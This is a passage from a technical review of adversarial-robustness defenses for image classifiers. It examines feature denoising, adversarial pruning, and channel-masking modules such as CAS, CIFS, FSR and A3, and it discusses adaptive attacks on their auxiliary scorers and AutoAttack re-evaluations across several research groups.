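### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that attacked images activate channels in parts of the picture with no relevant content. They treated these activations as noise and added blocks that smooth each channel across the image. In the best version, the smoothed activations at position $i$ are a weighted mean over all positions $j$:

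$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of all channels at position $i$, $f$ is a learned measure of similarity between positions, and $C(x)$ normalizes the weights. A small convolution then mixes the channels of $y$, and the block adds the result to its input. The block scores pairs of positions instead of channels, and it discards nothing outright. Every operation is differentiable. Xie and colleagues trained the whole network adversarially with 30-step PGD.

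They tested it on ImageNet against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Four blocks raised the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 52.5 to 55.7 percent under 10-step PGD, and from 39.2 to 42.6 percent under 2,000 steps. An earlier method scored 27.9 percent under the 10-step attack, but most of the improvement over it came from a stronger baseline, with only 3.2 points coming from the blocks.

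The gain did not shrink as the attack got longer. Xie and colleagues also tested a "null" block that kept the convolution but left out the denoising. It did worse than every denoising version, including several with the same number of parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the whole gain. Denoising alone was not enough either, since removing the convolution lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5 to 36.8 percent.

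The attacks in these tests aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all, so the accuracies are higher than an untargeted attack would leave. Xie and colleagues also trained both the baseline and the denoising network with label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues later found can inflate accuracy under PGD. Because both networks used it, the difference between them may be less affected than the absolute figures.

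Some outside evidence comes from a 2018 competition, in which a network with denoising blocks kept 50.6 percent accuracy against 48 attacks that Xie and colleagues had not seen, while the runner-up kept 40.8 percent. But the attackers had no access to the network, and the entries differed in much more than denoising. A brief search found no independent re-test on ImageNet, though one may exist. Kim and colleagues later included feature denoising in an AutoAttack comparison.

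### Adversarial neural pruning

None of the scores in CAS, CIFS or FSR directly measures how far an attack moves a feature. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define exactly that quantity and call it vulnerability. For feature $k$, with value $z_k$ on a clean image and $\tilde z_k$ on its attacked version, it is

$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\,|z_k - \tilde z_k| .$$

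It seems natural to remove the features with the highest $v_k$, and Madaan and colleagues describe their method in this way, but the training procedure works differently. It learns a mask $M$ by minimizing the classification loss on attacked images, together with a term that encourages sparsity. Vulnerability enters through a separate penalty on the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta\odot M,x,y) + \lambda V\big],$$

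where $J$ is the adversarial training loss, $V$ is the average vulnerability over the network, and $\odot$ applies the mask. A feature that moves a lot can therefore survive if it helps to classify attacked images.

On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the full method raised robust accuracy from 49.85 to 56.21 percent under 40-step PGD with $\epsilon=0.03$, and clean accuracy from 87.50 to 88.18 percent. It also removed about three quarters of the network's units. The paper's results make it possible to compare vulnerability with robust accuracy across several networks:

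| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, no adversarial training | 14.30 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training | 49.85 | 0.050 |
| Adversarial training of a Bayesian network | 51.87 | 0.267 |
| Adversarial training + vulnerability penalty | 51.52 | 0.024 |
| Adversarial training + pruning | 55.63 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial training + both | 56.21 | 0.019 |

The penalty alone halved vulnerability but gained only 1.7 points, while pruning alone reduced vulnerability by almost the same amount and gained 5.8 points. The Bayesian network, whose weights are random variables, was more than five times as vulnerable as the plain network by this measure but slightly more robust. Pruning without adversarial training gave lower vulnerability than adversarial training but far worse accuracy.

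Some of this follows from the definition of vulnerability. If a network halves a feature and doubles the weights applied to it, the predictions stay the same while the feature's vulnerability halves. A pruned feature also has zero vulnerability, so removing features lowers the average even if the remaining ones move as much as before. How far a feature moves matters only relative to how strongly the later layers depend on it and how large the margin is.

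The gain in accuracy also needs a stronger test. It hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD, which Madaan and colleagues took as a sign of reliable robustness. But the same 1,000-step attack left an undefended network with 13.68 percent accuracy, while PGD reduced Xiao and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to 0 percent at nearly the same perturbation limit. The architectures differ, but an attack that fails on about one in seven images against an undefended network has probably missed adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues mention the method among earlier defenses but did not re-test it.

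### Hard and smooth selection

SAP and k-winners-take-all both select activations by a rule that gives the attacker a useless gradient, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the attacker had a better gradient. With a smooth rule, the attack used in training can still find adversarial examples, so the network may learn the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. If a stronger attack then shows that the module's gain was not real, the network should usually lose a few points of accuracy, not all of it. Feature denoising fits this pattern so far, with a claimed gain of about three points over a strong baseline.

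Athalye and colleagues point out that even a network built entirely from differentiable operations can have gradients that lead an attacker away from the highest loss. CAS combines a smooth rule with an abrupt switch of masks when the auxiliary classifier's prediction changes.

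## Attacks aimed at the part that does the scoring

That switch gives an attacker another target besides the final prediction. The auxiliary classifier in a CAS module has its own adversarial examples, which an attack on the final prediction can miss.

### How an attack can miss the switch

In an invented example, a network has three pooled channels, two classes, and a CAS module just before the final layer. An image of class A has activations (1.0, 0.9, 0.2). The auxiliary classifier and the final layer both use weights (1, 0, 0.5) for A and (0, 1, 0.5) for B. The auxiliary logits are 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, a margin of 0.1. Because A's logit is higher, the module multiplies the channels by A's weights, which gives (1.0, 0, 0.1). The final logits are then 1.05 for A and 0.05 for B, so the mask has increased the margin from 0.1 to 1.0.

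With these weights, the final margin depends on only one channel at a time:

$$z_A - z_B = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } a_1 > a_2,\\ -a_2 & \text{if } a_1 < a_2.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the attacker can change each channel by up to 0.08. On the clean image, the final margin has zero slope with respect to channel 2, so an attack on the final loss lowers channel 1 and leaves the others unchanged. An attack on the auxiliary loss instead reduces $a_1-a_2$ by lowering channel 1 and raising channel 2.

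| | Channels | Auxiliary margin | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (1.00, 0.90, 0.20) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Attack on the final loss | (0.92, 0.90, 0.20) | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Attack on the auxiliary loss | (0.92, 0.98, 0.20) | −0.06 | −0.98 |

Attacking the auxiliary loss swaps the mask, and the network then predicts B by a wide margin. The large final margin on the clean image did not prevent this, because changes of just over 0.05 in the first two channels are enough to flip the auxiliary prediction.

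In this example, adding the auxiliary loss to the final loss with even a tiny weight would fix the attack, because it would provide the missing gradient for channel 2. In a real network, the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many channels. The two losses can then have gradients of opposite sign at the same pixel, and the weight on the auxiliary loss determines which way the attack changes that pixel.

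### Varying the attacker's weight on CAS

Yan and colleagues tested this on CAS. Bai and colleagues had attacked it with the same weight $\beta$ on the auxiliary loss they used in training, but Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose $\beta$ from seven values ranging from 0 to infinity. At 0 the attack targets only the final prediction, and at infinity it targets only the auxiliary classifiers. They also attacked each module's auxiliary classifier separately. Their CAS and CIFS networks were both ResNet-18s with two modules, trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and tested at the last epoch. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

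| Target of the attack | CAS, PGD-20 | CAS, C&W | CAS, PGD-100 | CIFS, PGD-20 | CIFS, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss only ($\beta=0$) | 88.45 | 88.52 | 88.24 | 52.64 | 49.94 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 61.36 | 85.51 | 62.40 | 51.40 | 49.42 |
| $\beta=1$ | 52.86 | 62.34 | 56.02 | 51.28 | 48.74 |
| $\beta=2$ | 49.76 | 54.94 | 50.62 | 51.23 | 48.79 |
| $\beta=10$ | 47.47 | 49.35 | 47.70 | 51.27 | 48.70 |
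| $\beta=100$ | 47.04 | 48.36 | 46.74 | 51.41 | 48.80 |
| Both auxiliary losses only | 47.06 | 48.31 | 46.55 | 51.45 | 48.82 |
| Module 1 only | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 | 54.96 | 52.82 |
| Module 2 only | 87.87 | 87.79 | 87.72 | 52.30 | 50.03 |

With plain adversarial training and no module, the same network kept 46.62 percent accuracy under PGD-20, 45.95 under C&W and 44.72 under PGD-100. CAS therefore looked 3.1 points better under PGD-20 at $\beta=2$, but 1.3 points worse when the attack targeted module 1. Under PGD-100, CAS was 1.5 points worse against the strongest attack.

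The result at $\beta=0$ is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 86.73 percent. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, discusses another defense with this symptom. Its accuracy rose from 83 percent on clean images to 94 percent under attack. Its designers replied that the defense removes noise from the images. Carlini answers that, if so, returning each image unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one they used. He reduced the defense's accuracy to 0 percent by changing one line of code.

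The other rows also show signs of gradient masking. At $\beta=0.1$, one-step FGSM was a stronger attack than PGD-20 on the same combined loss, leaving 58.61 percent accuracy. Between $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, PGD-100 was weaker than PGD-20, which suggests that the extra steps often led away from adversarial examples. This stopped only when the auxiliary loss made up nearly all of the total.

The sweep may partly explain the strange C&W results in the CAS paper. When a margin loss includes both the final and auxiliary logits, large final logits could outweigh the auxiliary term. Consistent with this, C&W needed far more auxiliary weight than PGD-20 to succeed in Yan and colleagues' test. When they aimed C&W at module 1 alone, it was slightly stronger than PGD-20, as it was against the plain network. But Bai and colleagues had also aimed both attacks at the auxiliary classifier alone, and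 C&W left 57.79 percent accuracy compared with 47.99 percent for PGD-20. Large final logits can't explain that gap because the test left out the final loss, so their version of C&W may have had some other fault.

### Why the final loss might point the wrong way

Yan and colleagues do not explain why accuracy rises at $\beta=0$. A likely cause is that CAS multipliers can be negative. Take a channel that the auxiliary classifier treats as evidence for B, with a weight of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. During training, the module multiplies this channel by −0.5 on every image of A and by 0.5 on every image of B. The final layer receives negative values for A and positive ones for B, so it tends to learn weights with the same signs. If those weights are also −0.5 and 0.5, the channel's contribution to the final margin on an image of A is

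$$(-0.5-0.5)\times(-0.5\,a) = 0.5\,a .$$

An attack on the final loss therefore lowers the channel's activation. This gives the auxiliary classifier less evidence for B, so the correct mask is less likely to be replaced.

The same reversal could correct the network's output on images that it gets wrong when clean. Suppose the auxiliary classifier mistakes an image of A for B, and consider a channel with weights of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Its multiplier is then −0.5 and it contributes $-0.5\,a$ to the final margin, so the attack raises $a$. This adds evidence for A, which may switch the mask to the right class.

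Two results in the table fit this account. CIFS multipliers are never negative, and CIFS shows no such failure at $\beta=0$. Attacking module 2 of CAS alone also left accuracy above the clean level. If module 2 comes after module 1, its auxiliary classifier works on channels that module 1 has already multiplied, so its gradient could be reversed too. That order is uncertain, because Yan and colleagues elsewhere label the last block P1 and the one before it P2. An error in the attack code could also cause this symptom, for example if the code computed gradients with the true class's mask but tested with the predicted class's mask. Comparing the signs of the auxiliary and final gradients in a trained CAS network would directly test for the reversal.

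### When the final prediction follows the auxiliary one

CAS should be about as robust as plain adversarial training. In Bai and colleagues' main design, the auxiliary classifier is a linear layer on the pooled channels of the last block, trained on attacked images. An ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training makes its final prediction the same way. If the final prediction in CAS always follows the auxiliary one, the whole network can be only as robust as the auxiliary classifier.

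Bai and colleagues tested the auxiliary classifier separately. Under a PGD-20 attack on its loss, it classified 47.99 percent of images correctly, compared with 46.50 percent for a plain adversarially trained network. With TRADES the figures were 54.11 and 52.80 percent, and with MART 54.48 and 52.67. They concluded that the module is robust by itself. These gains of 1.3 to 1.8 points are smaller than most of those they reported for the complete network, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from attacks that failed to change the auxiliary prediction. On clean images, the auxiliary classifier scored 84.95 percent and the complete AT+CAS network 86.79, so the network's final prediction does not always match the auxiliary one.

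Yan and colleagues found much closer agreement in a version of CIFS that scores channels using only the probe's top class, as CAS does. They compared it with versions that use the top two or three, all under PGD-20:

| Classes used for the scores | Clean accuracy | Attack on probe, probe's accuracy | Attack on probe, final accuracy | Adaptive attack, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
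| Top two | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| Top three | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With the top class alone, all three results under attack are identical. Yan and colleagues infer that once an adversarial example fools the probe, the final prediction is also wrong. Equal totals don't prove that the same images failed, but a match to the second decimal in all three tests is very unlikely to be a coincidence. One would also expect the same images to fail if the later layers had learned to infer the class from the mask, which always matches the true class in training.

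This version was only 0.6 points more robust than the plain network, although its clean accuracy was 3.1 points higher. CAS also raised clean accuracy, and both modules build the mask from a single class. When the auxiliary classifier identifies the correct class, such a mask can strengthen the network's prediction of that class without making the prediction any harder for an attack to change.

### CIFS under the same attacks

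CIFS with the top two classes held up much better in the sweep, with accuracy under PGD-100 between 48.70 and 49.94 percent across the seven values of $\beta$. Attacking a single probe was less effective than attacking the combined loss. The worst result was 4.0 points above plain adversarial training at the last epoch, but the gain nearly disappeared at the best epoch. So the scores do not seem to be a weak point in CIFS under these losses.

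Yan and colleagues also point to images that fooled the probe but not the final layer, and describe them as purified. When the attack targeted the probe, the probe's accuracy was 48.72 percent and final accuracy was 54.96 percent, so the later layers corrected the probe's mistake on at least 6 percent of the images. However, that attack did not target the later layers, and its result matches the one for module 1 alone. When they attacked both probes, final accuracy fell to 51.45 percent.

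The CIFS paper also argues that CIFS is safer because an attacker must search exhaustively for the right loss. But in the paper's own sweep, any $\beta$ from 1 to 100 gives almost the same result, so the search doesn't need to be exhaustive. An attacker with full access could also easily search over a few weights.

A stronger test would exploit how CIFS chooses its mask. Cross-entropy on the probe can rise a great deal when a single wrong class overtakes the true one, but that leaves a linear probe's mask unchanged. To remove the true class from the top two, the attack has to lift two wrong classes above it. A suitable loss is

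$$L_{\text{top-2}} = p_{(2)} - p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probe's logit for the true class and $p_{(2)}$ is the second-highest logit among the wrong classes. If an image of a cat has logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.8 for dog and 1.5 for bird, the ordinary attack has only to close a gap of 0.2. The top-two attack has to raise bird above cat as well, a gap of 1.5. It is therefore harder to carry out, but if it succeeds, the mask no longer takes the true class into account. The attacker could add this term to the final loss and vary its weight. Yan and colleagues did not report such an attack.

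### How strict the sweep was

For each attack, Yan and colleagues used the value of $\beta$ that gave the lowest accuracy over the whole test set. A stricter evaluation would try every value on each image and count the image as robust only if none of them defeated it. Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\beta=10$ each defeat 51 of 100 images, but three of the images defeated at $\beta=10$ survive at $\beta=1$. Either value alone gives 49 percent accuracy, but trying both on each image gives 46 percent. Their results are therefore upper bounds on the robust accuracy of both CAS and CIFS.

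The CIFS paper proposed a rival to CAS and tested a CAS network that its own team had trained. A poorly trained copy would make CIFS look better, but there is little sign of this. The copy nearly matched the published network in clean accuracy, at 86.73 percent against 86.79. Under the joint attack at $\beta=2$, it was slightly more robust than Bai and colleagues had reported, by 0.9 percentage points for PGD-20 and 1.6 for C&W. The different conclusion about CAS therefore seems to come mainly from the choice of attack.

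The copy had two modules, whereas the original used one for its main ResNet-18 results. Bai and colleagues had found that adding a second module in the third block lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.88 to 48.27 percent. The exact deficit of 1.5 points may therefore not apply to the one-module version, though the lesson about $\beta$ is unaffected. In Bai and colleagues' own margin-decomposition test on the auxiliary loss, CAS stayed ahead of the baseline.

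CAS also did worse than plain adversarial training in Yan and colleagues' other PGD-100 comparisons:

| Dataset and checkpoint | Plain | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last | 44.72 | 43.22 | 48.70 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 49.47 | 45.69 | 49.76 |
| SVHN, last | 45.81 | 43.75 | 47.49 |
| SVHN, best | 47.59 | 46.39 | 48.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last | 60.99 | 59.51 | 65.50 |

The tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, used a much larger limit of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. CAS trails the plain network by 3.8 points at the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, but by only one or two points in the other four comparisons. Sampling error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about half a point for each network, and the two checkpoints from one dataset are not independent. These results are too weak to show that CAS reliably reduces robustness, but none of them supports the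 claim that it increases robustness.

### What an attack on FSR would target

In FSR, no class decision can switch the mask, so an attacker would instead try to raise the Separation Net's scores for the activations that the attack has distorted. The module would then leave those activations uncorrected.

Suppose an attack raises an activation from 1.0 to 1.6, and the Recalibration Net would correct it by −0.6. With a score of −0.5, the mask value is 0.007, so the module applies almost all of the correction and returns the activation to about 1.0. If the attacker can raise the score to 0.5, the mask value becomes 0.993 and the activation stays near 1.6. In a real network, the Recalibration Net's input would also change, which could help or hinder the attacker.

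An equivalent of the $\beta$ sweep could reuse FSR's own training losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{CE}(p,y) + \beta_1\,\text{CE}\big(h(f^+),y\big) + \beta_2\,\text{CE}\big(h(\tilde f^-),y\big).$$

The first auxiliary term corrupts the part of the features that the module labels as robust, and the second corrupts the part it has corrected. The classifier $h$ is not used at test time, but an attacker with the trained weights can still compute its loss. Fooling $h$ is a weaker attack than fooling the auxiliary classifier in CAS, because $h$ does not affect the final prediction. So if the sweep had no effect, that would not show that the Separation Net is robust, and an attack on the scores themselves would still be necessary.

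Such an attack may need a better gradient for the mask. Raising the temperature from FSR's 0.1 to 1 would make the mask's slope more than 400 times as large at a score of −1. The attacker can use the real mask in the forward pass and the slope of the softer mask when computing the gradient, much as Dhillon and Carlini did when they ignored the pruning in SAP. Because such substitutions can also weaken an attack, the evaluator should run the attack with and without the substitution.

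Kim and colleagues knew that a mask can hide gradients, and in their supplement they compared the smooth mask with one that rounds every value to 0 or 1. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.41 percent with the smooth mask and 44.26 percent with the rounded one. They attribute the difference partly to the smooth mask preventing gradient masking. But the rounded mask also did worse under PGD-20, at 49.21 percent compared with 52.47 percent. Gradient masking would normally have raised its PGD-20 score, so a simpler explanation is that the rounded mask did not train as well.

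Kim and colleagues report no attack aimed at the Separation Net or its losses, and a search of the web and preprints up to 2026 found none by anyone else. The effort required does not explain this absence, since Kim and colleagues have released code for training and testing FSR, and at the speed they report, training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs takes a little over three hours.

### A3 and other relatives

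The mask values are the natural target in A3. When the factor $\rho$ is 0.90, a channel keeps a tenth of its activation if its mask value is 1 and nine tenths if it is 0. Flipping the value from 1 to 0 on a channel that supports a wrong class would therefore increase its contribution ninefold, and the opposite flip on a channel that supports the true class would cut its contribution to a ninth. Because every score depends on all the pooled channels, an attacker might flip one channel's mask value by changing other channels.

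The factor $\rho$ is a less promising target. Lowering it would let suspect channels keep more of their activation, but the attacker could lower it only by shrinking those same channels. As with FSR, it is probably better to attack the final loss with a softened gradient for the mask, then count the mask values that differ between clean and attacked images. If standard PGD almost never flips a mask value and the purpose-built attack often does, the robustness measured with standard PGD is probably too high.

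The A3 paper's main comparison includes FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, C&W and the Ensemble measure, none of which is designed to manipulate a mask. The paper dates from June 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack A3. FTA2C uses the same kind of mask as FSR and would need a similar test.

*Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes an attack that multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by its weight for the image's class, then searches for a perturbation that disrupts these weighted features. The paper uses the resulting images to train a denoiser, but an evaluator could apply the same idea to the output of FSR or A3. The objective does not rely on the final logits, so a misleading final margin would not affect it. But a large change in the features may leave the predicted class unchanged, so this method would work best as a starting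 point for an attack on the final loss.

Testing attacks on the scoring part is especially important when a defense reports a high C&W score. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* introduces EWAS, which rescales single activations instead of whole channels. It reports 82.35 percent accuracy under C&W for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a gain of 37.65 points. CAS kept 85.51 percent under the same kind of attack at $\beta=0.1$, but only 44.18 percent when the attack targeted module 1. EWAS may behave differently, but we can't tell from its C&W score alone.

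## Results when the defenses are retrained and tested with AutoAttack

CAS's gain under C&W with TRADES ranged from 16.3 points to 0.1, depending on who trained the networks and ran the attack. AutoAttack has fixed settings, so evaluators have fewer choices to make. Four of the module papers used it on ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and three of them also retrained earlier defenses. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly under AutoAttack.

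| Tested by | Plain AT | CAS | CIFS | FSR | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, last checkpoint | 41.90 | 44.74 | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, best checkpoint | 46.58 | 47.40 | – | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues, last checkpoint, two of the four attacks, 2,000 images | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11 | 44.23 | 43.94 | 46.41 | Feature denoising 44.57 |
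| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 | 45.92 | FTA2C 45.42, EMFF 45.84, A3 47.28 |

In each paper's own tests, its module beats plain adversarial training, by 2.2 to 3.0 points except for CAS at its best checkpoint. Other groups that retrained the modules got much weaker results. CAS networks ranged from 1.3 points below the plain network to 0.1 above it, and CIFS networks fell 0.2 and 0.6 points below. FSR still gained 1.6 points. No other group seems to have retrained A3.

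The plain networks also vary, from 41.90 to 46.58 percent, although all four groups trained the same architecture against 10-step PGD with the same limit and step size. This 4.7-point spread is larger than any module's gain in the table.

### When training stopped

All four groups cut the learning rate after epochs 75 and 90. Bai and colleagues then trained until epoch 200, and their plain network scored 41.90 percent. Yan and colleagues stopped at epoch 120 and got 44.00 percent, while the other two groups stopped at epoch 100 and got 44.11 and 44.28 percent. These scores exclude best-checkpoint results. Robust overfitting would produce this pattern, since it gets worse the longer a network trains at a low learning rate. But training length may not be the only cause, because Bai and Yan's groups also used a weight decay of 0.0002 and the others used 0.0005.

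Bai and colleagues tested both the best and last checkpoints, which shows how much of the CAS gain comes from the baseline's decline between them. CAS gained 2.8 points over plain adversarial training at the last checkpoint and 0.8 at the best. Stopping plain training early gave 46.58 percent, 1.8 points more than the CAS network had at the end. With TRADES, the gain was 0.9 points at the last checkpoint and 0.1 at the best. Only with MART was the gain larger at the best checkpoint, at 1.4 points compared with 0.9 at the last.

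They describe the improvement under AutoAttack as real and substantial. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the sampling error is about half a point per network, so gains of 0.8 and 0.1 points are hard to tell from chance.

At the best checkpoint, CIFS has been compared with the plain network only under weaker attacks. Its lead under PGD-100 shrank from 4.0 points to 0.3 at that checkpoint, and AutoAttack would probably have turned this into a deficit. In the tests by Kim and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of CIFS by 4.2 and 5.8 points compared with PGD-100, but that of the plain networks by only 2.3 and 3.2. If the same gap held for the best checkpoints of Yan and colleagues, CIFS would end up about two points behind. This estimate extrapolates across different training runs and would need a direct test to confirm it.

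### A partial AutoAttack

Yan and colleagues used one Auto-PGD attack and Square Attack, and limited the test to 200 images per class because Square Attack needs many queries. CIFS scored higher than the plain network in all three comparisons, by 2.2 points on ResNet-18, 2.6 on WideResNet-28-10 and 1.5 on SVHN. CAS scored lower than the plain network in all three, by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

Each score is based on 2,000 images and has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. CIFS's lead on ResNet-18 amounts to 44 images, and CAS's deficit to 26. The differences are somewhat more reliable than the individual scores because all the networks were tested on the same images, but CAS's deficit is still small.

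The missing attacks may matter more. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack's components separately on two strong CIFAR-10 networks. On one network, the full ensemble reduced accuracy to 67.73 percent. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it almost as far, to 67.78 percent, but Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 70.36 percent and Square Attack at 74.05 percent. The pattern was nearly the same on the other network. Combining Square Attack with the cross-entropy version could overestimate robustness by two or three points. Using the DLR version instead would avoid almost all of that error.

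Yan and colleagues do not say which loss they used. Their plain ResNet-18 scored 0.7 points lower than under PGD-100, and their plain WideResNet-28-10 scored 0.1 points higher. These small differences suggest a weak version of the attack, although an easy sample of images could also explain them.

### Networks retrained by competitors

A group that retrains a competitor's module has less reason to tune it carefully than to tune its own. Low robust accuracy alone isn't enough to show that the module was retrained poorly, because the original result might have been inflated. Clean accuracy is a useful second check, since it doesn't depend on the attack.

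CAS raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points in its own paper, by 2.2 in the copy that Yan and colleagues trained, and by 0.8 in the copy that Kim and colleagues trained. Gonçalves and colleagues used the official code and recommended settings, but in their tests clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 82.45%, and CAS also lowered it on every other dataset and network they compared. Their CAS networks differ in some way from the earlier ones, so their AutoAttack scores for CAS may not apply to the original.

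CIFS has a similar problem. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points in its own paper, but by 5.2 in the test by Kim and colleagues and 4.4 in the test by Gonçalves and colleagues. Both groups report training with a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 in the original, which could explain some of the difference.

The re-tests of FSR look more consistent. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points in the original and by 2.3 in the replication. Under AutoAttack, however, FSR's gain shrank with every training method. Kim and colleagues had reported gains of 2.3 points over plain adversarial training, 1.6 over TRADES and 2.3 over MART. Gonçalves and colleagues found gains of 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

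### Eighteen settings in one comparison

The largest comparison so far is the one by Gonçalves and colleagues. They trained each defense on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, and combined it with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. That makes 18 settings, each with its own baseline. Averaging their results over all 18 gives the following changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

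| Module | Average change, PGD-20 | Average change, AutoAttack | Range, AutoAttack | Settings above baseline, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −0.06 | −1.25 | −2.13 to −0.68 | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS | +0.24 | −1.11 | −1.82 to −0.51 | 0 of 18 |
| FSR | +0.23 | +0.21 | −1.80 to +1.64 | 14 of 18 |
| FTA2C | +0.52 | +0.13 | −1.63 to +1.70 | 11 of 18 |
| EMFF | +1.53 | +1.32 | −0.27 to +2.76 | 17 of 18 |
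| A3 | +4.23 | +2.28 | +0.87 to +4.26 | 18 of 18 |

CAS and CIFS were about level with the plain networks under PGD-20 and on the Ensemble measure, so their deficit of more than a point under AutoAttack comes from adversarial examples that only AutoAttack found. Its targeted attacks may explain this, because they try to push the image toward one wrong class after another. With CAS or CIFS, each class can bring in a different mask, so the attack may find a mask that is easy to trigger. Breaking down the CAS and CIFS results by AutoAttack component would test this, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not do so.

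If CAS had no effect and each setting were an independent coin toss, CAS would fall below the baseline in all 18 settings about once in 262,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. But the same team ran every setting with the same code, and a single mistake in training or attacking CAS could have affected all of them. The odd clean accuracies make such a mistake a serious possibility. For CAS, at least, the result agrees with that of the adaptive attack by Yan and colleagues.

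FSR's results were mixed despite its 14 wins. If each comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more wins would occur about 1.5 percent of the time, but six of the 14 gains are smaller than half a point. FSR improved accuracy in all six CIFAR-10 settings, by an average of 0.7 points, but its average change was close to zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The largest losses were with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 23.70 to 22.28 percent with plain adversarial training and from 23.96 to 22.16 percent with MART.

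Another group obtained the opposite result for one of those two settings. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, FSR raises the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 27.86 to 28.56 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 51.69 to 53.03 percent on CIFAR-10. The paper proposes a competing module, so its authors had no incentive to favor FSR.

Differences between the two groups' baselines may explain the conflict, but checkpoint choice alone can't explain why FSR's effect changed sign. The plain network in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* is more robust than the one Gonçalves and colleagues trained, by 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. It follows the method of Rice and colleagues, who choose the checkpoint with held-out images, whereas Gonçalves and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs. An early-stopped baseline would normally make it harder for a module to show a gain, yet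 FSR gained more in the paper with the stronger baseline. Neither paper reports repeated runs that would show how much FSR's results vary between training runs.

Gonçalves and colleagues also included two defenses that, unlike FSR, don't score activations for robustness. FPCM adjusts the balance of low and high frequencies in the features, and RiFT fine-tunes a network after adversarial training. On ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, FPCM scored 46.14 percent and RiFT 46.21 percent, slightly above FSR's 45.92 percent, so scoring activations brought no visible advantage in that setting.

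The individual numbers warrant some caution. For WideResNet with MART, the RiFT results on CIFAR-10 are identical to those for TRADES, and the CIFAR-100 results are identical to those for plain adversarial training, which must be a copying error. The rows for the modules in the table above show no such repetition, but nobody outside the group has checked them.

### How much of A3's gain survived

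A3 was the only module that improved on the baseline in all 18 settings. It had the highest AutoAttack score in 16 of them, according to the results of Gonçalves and colleagues, although they say it was highest in all 18. In the other two, both on Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet, EMFF scored higher by 0.9 points with TRADES and 0.7 points with MART.

A3's gain depends heavily on the attack. With plain adversarial training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it was 9.54 points under PGD-20 but 3.00 under AutoAttack, less than a third as much. With MART, it fell from 6.93 points to 1.41. The drop was smaller with TRADES, from 3.51 to 2.29. Over all 18 settings, the average gain under AutoAttack was a little more than half of that under PGD-20.

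The gain was 9.50 points under PGD-100, almost the same as under PGD-20, so running PGD for longer did not reveal the problem. Gonçalves and colleagues present a curve of accuracy against the number of steps as evidence against gradient masking, but such a curve would look reassuring for this network even though C&W had already cut the gain by more than half.

Their confidence measurements offer one possible explanation. On correctly classified clean images, the plain network gave its predicted class an average probability of 84 percent, and the A3 network gave 71 percent. Under PGD-20 the figures were 80 and 61 percent. Ma and colleagues had found that label smoothing, which also makes networks less confident, inflates accuracy under PGD. A3 might gain some of its PGD accuracy in the same way. A direct test would be to train the plain network with label smoothing until its confidence matched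 A3's, then compare the two under PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

Tuning to the test set explains little of A3's gain under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues chose A3's settings using ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the gain still averaged 2.2 points across the other 17 cases. An untested weakness in the mask could still explain the gain.

### What AutoAttack can miss

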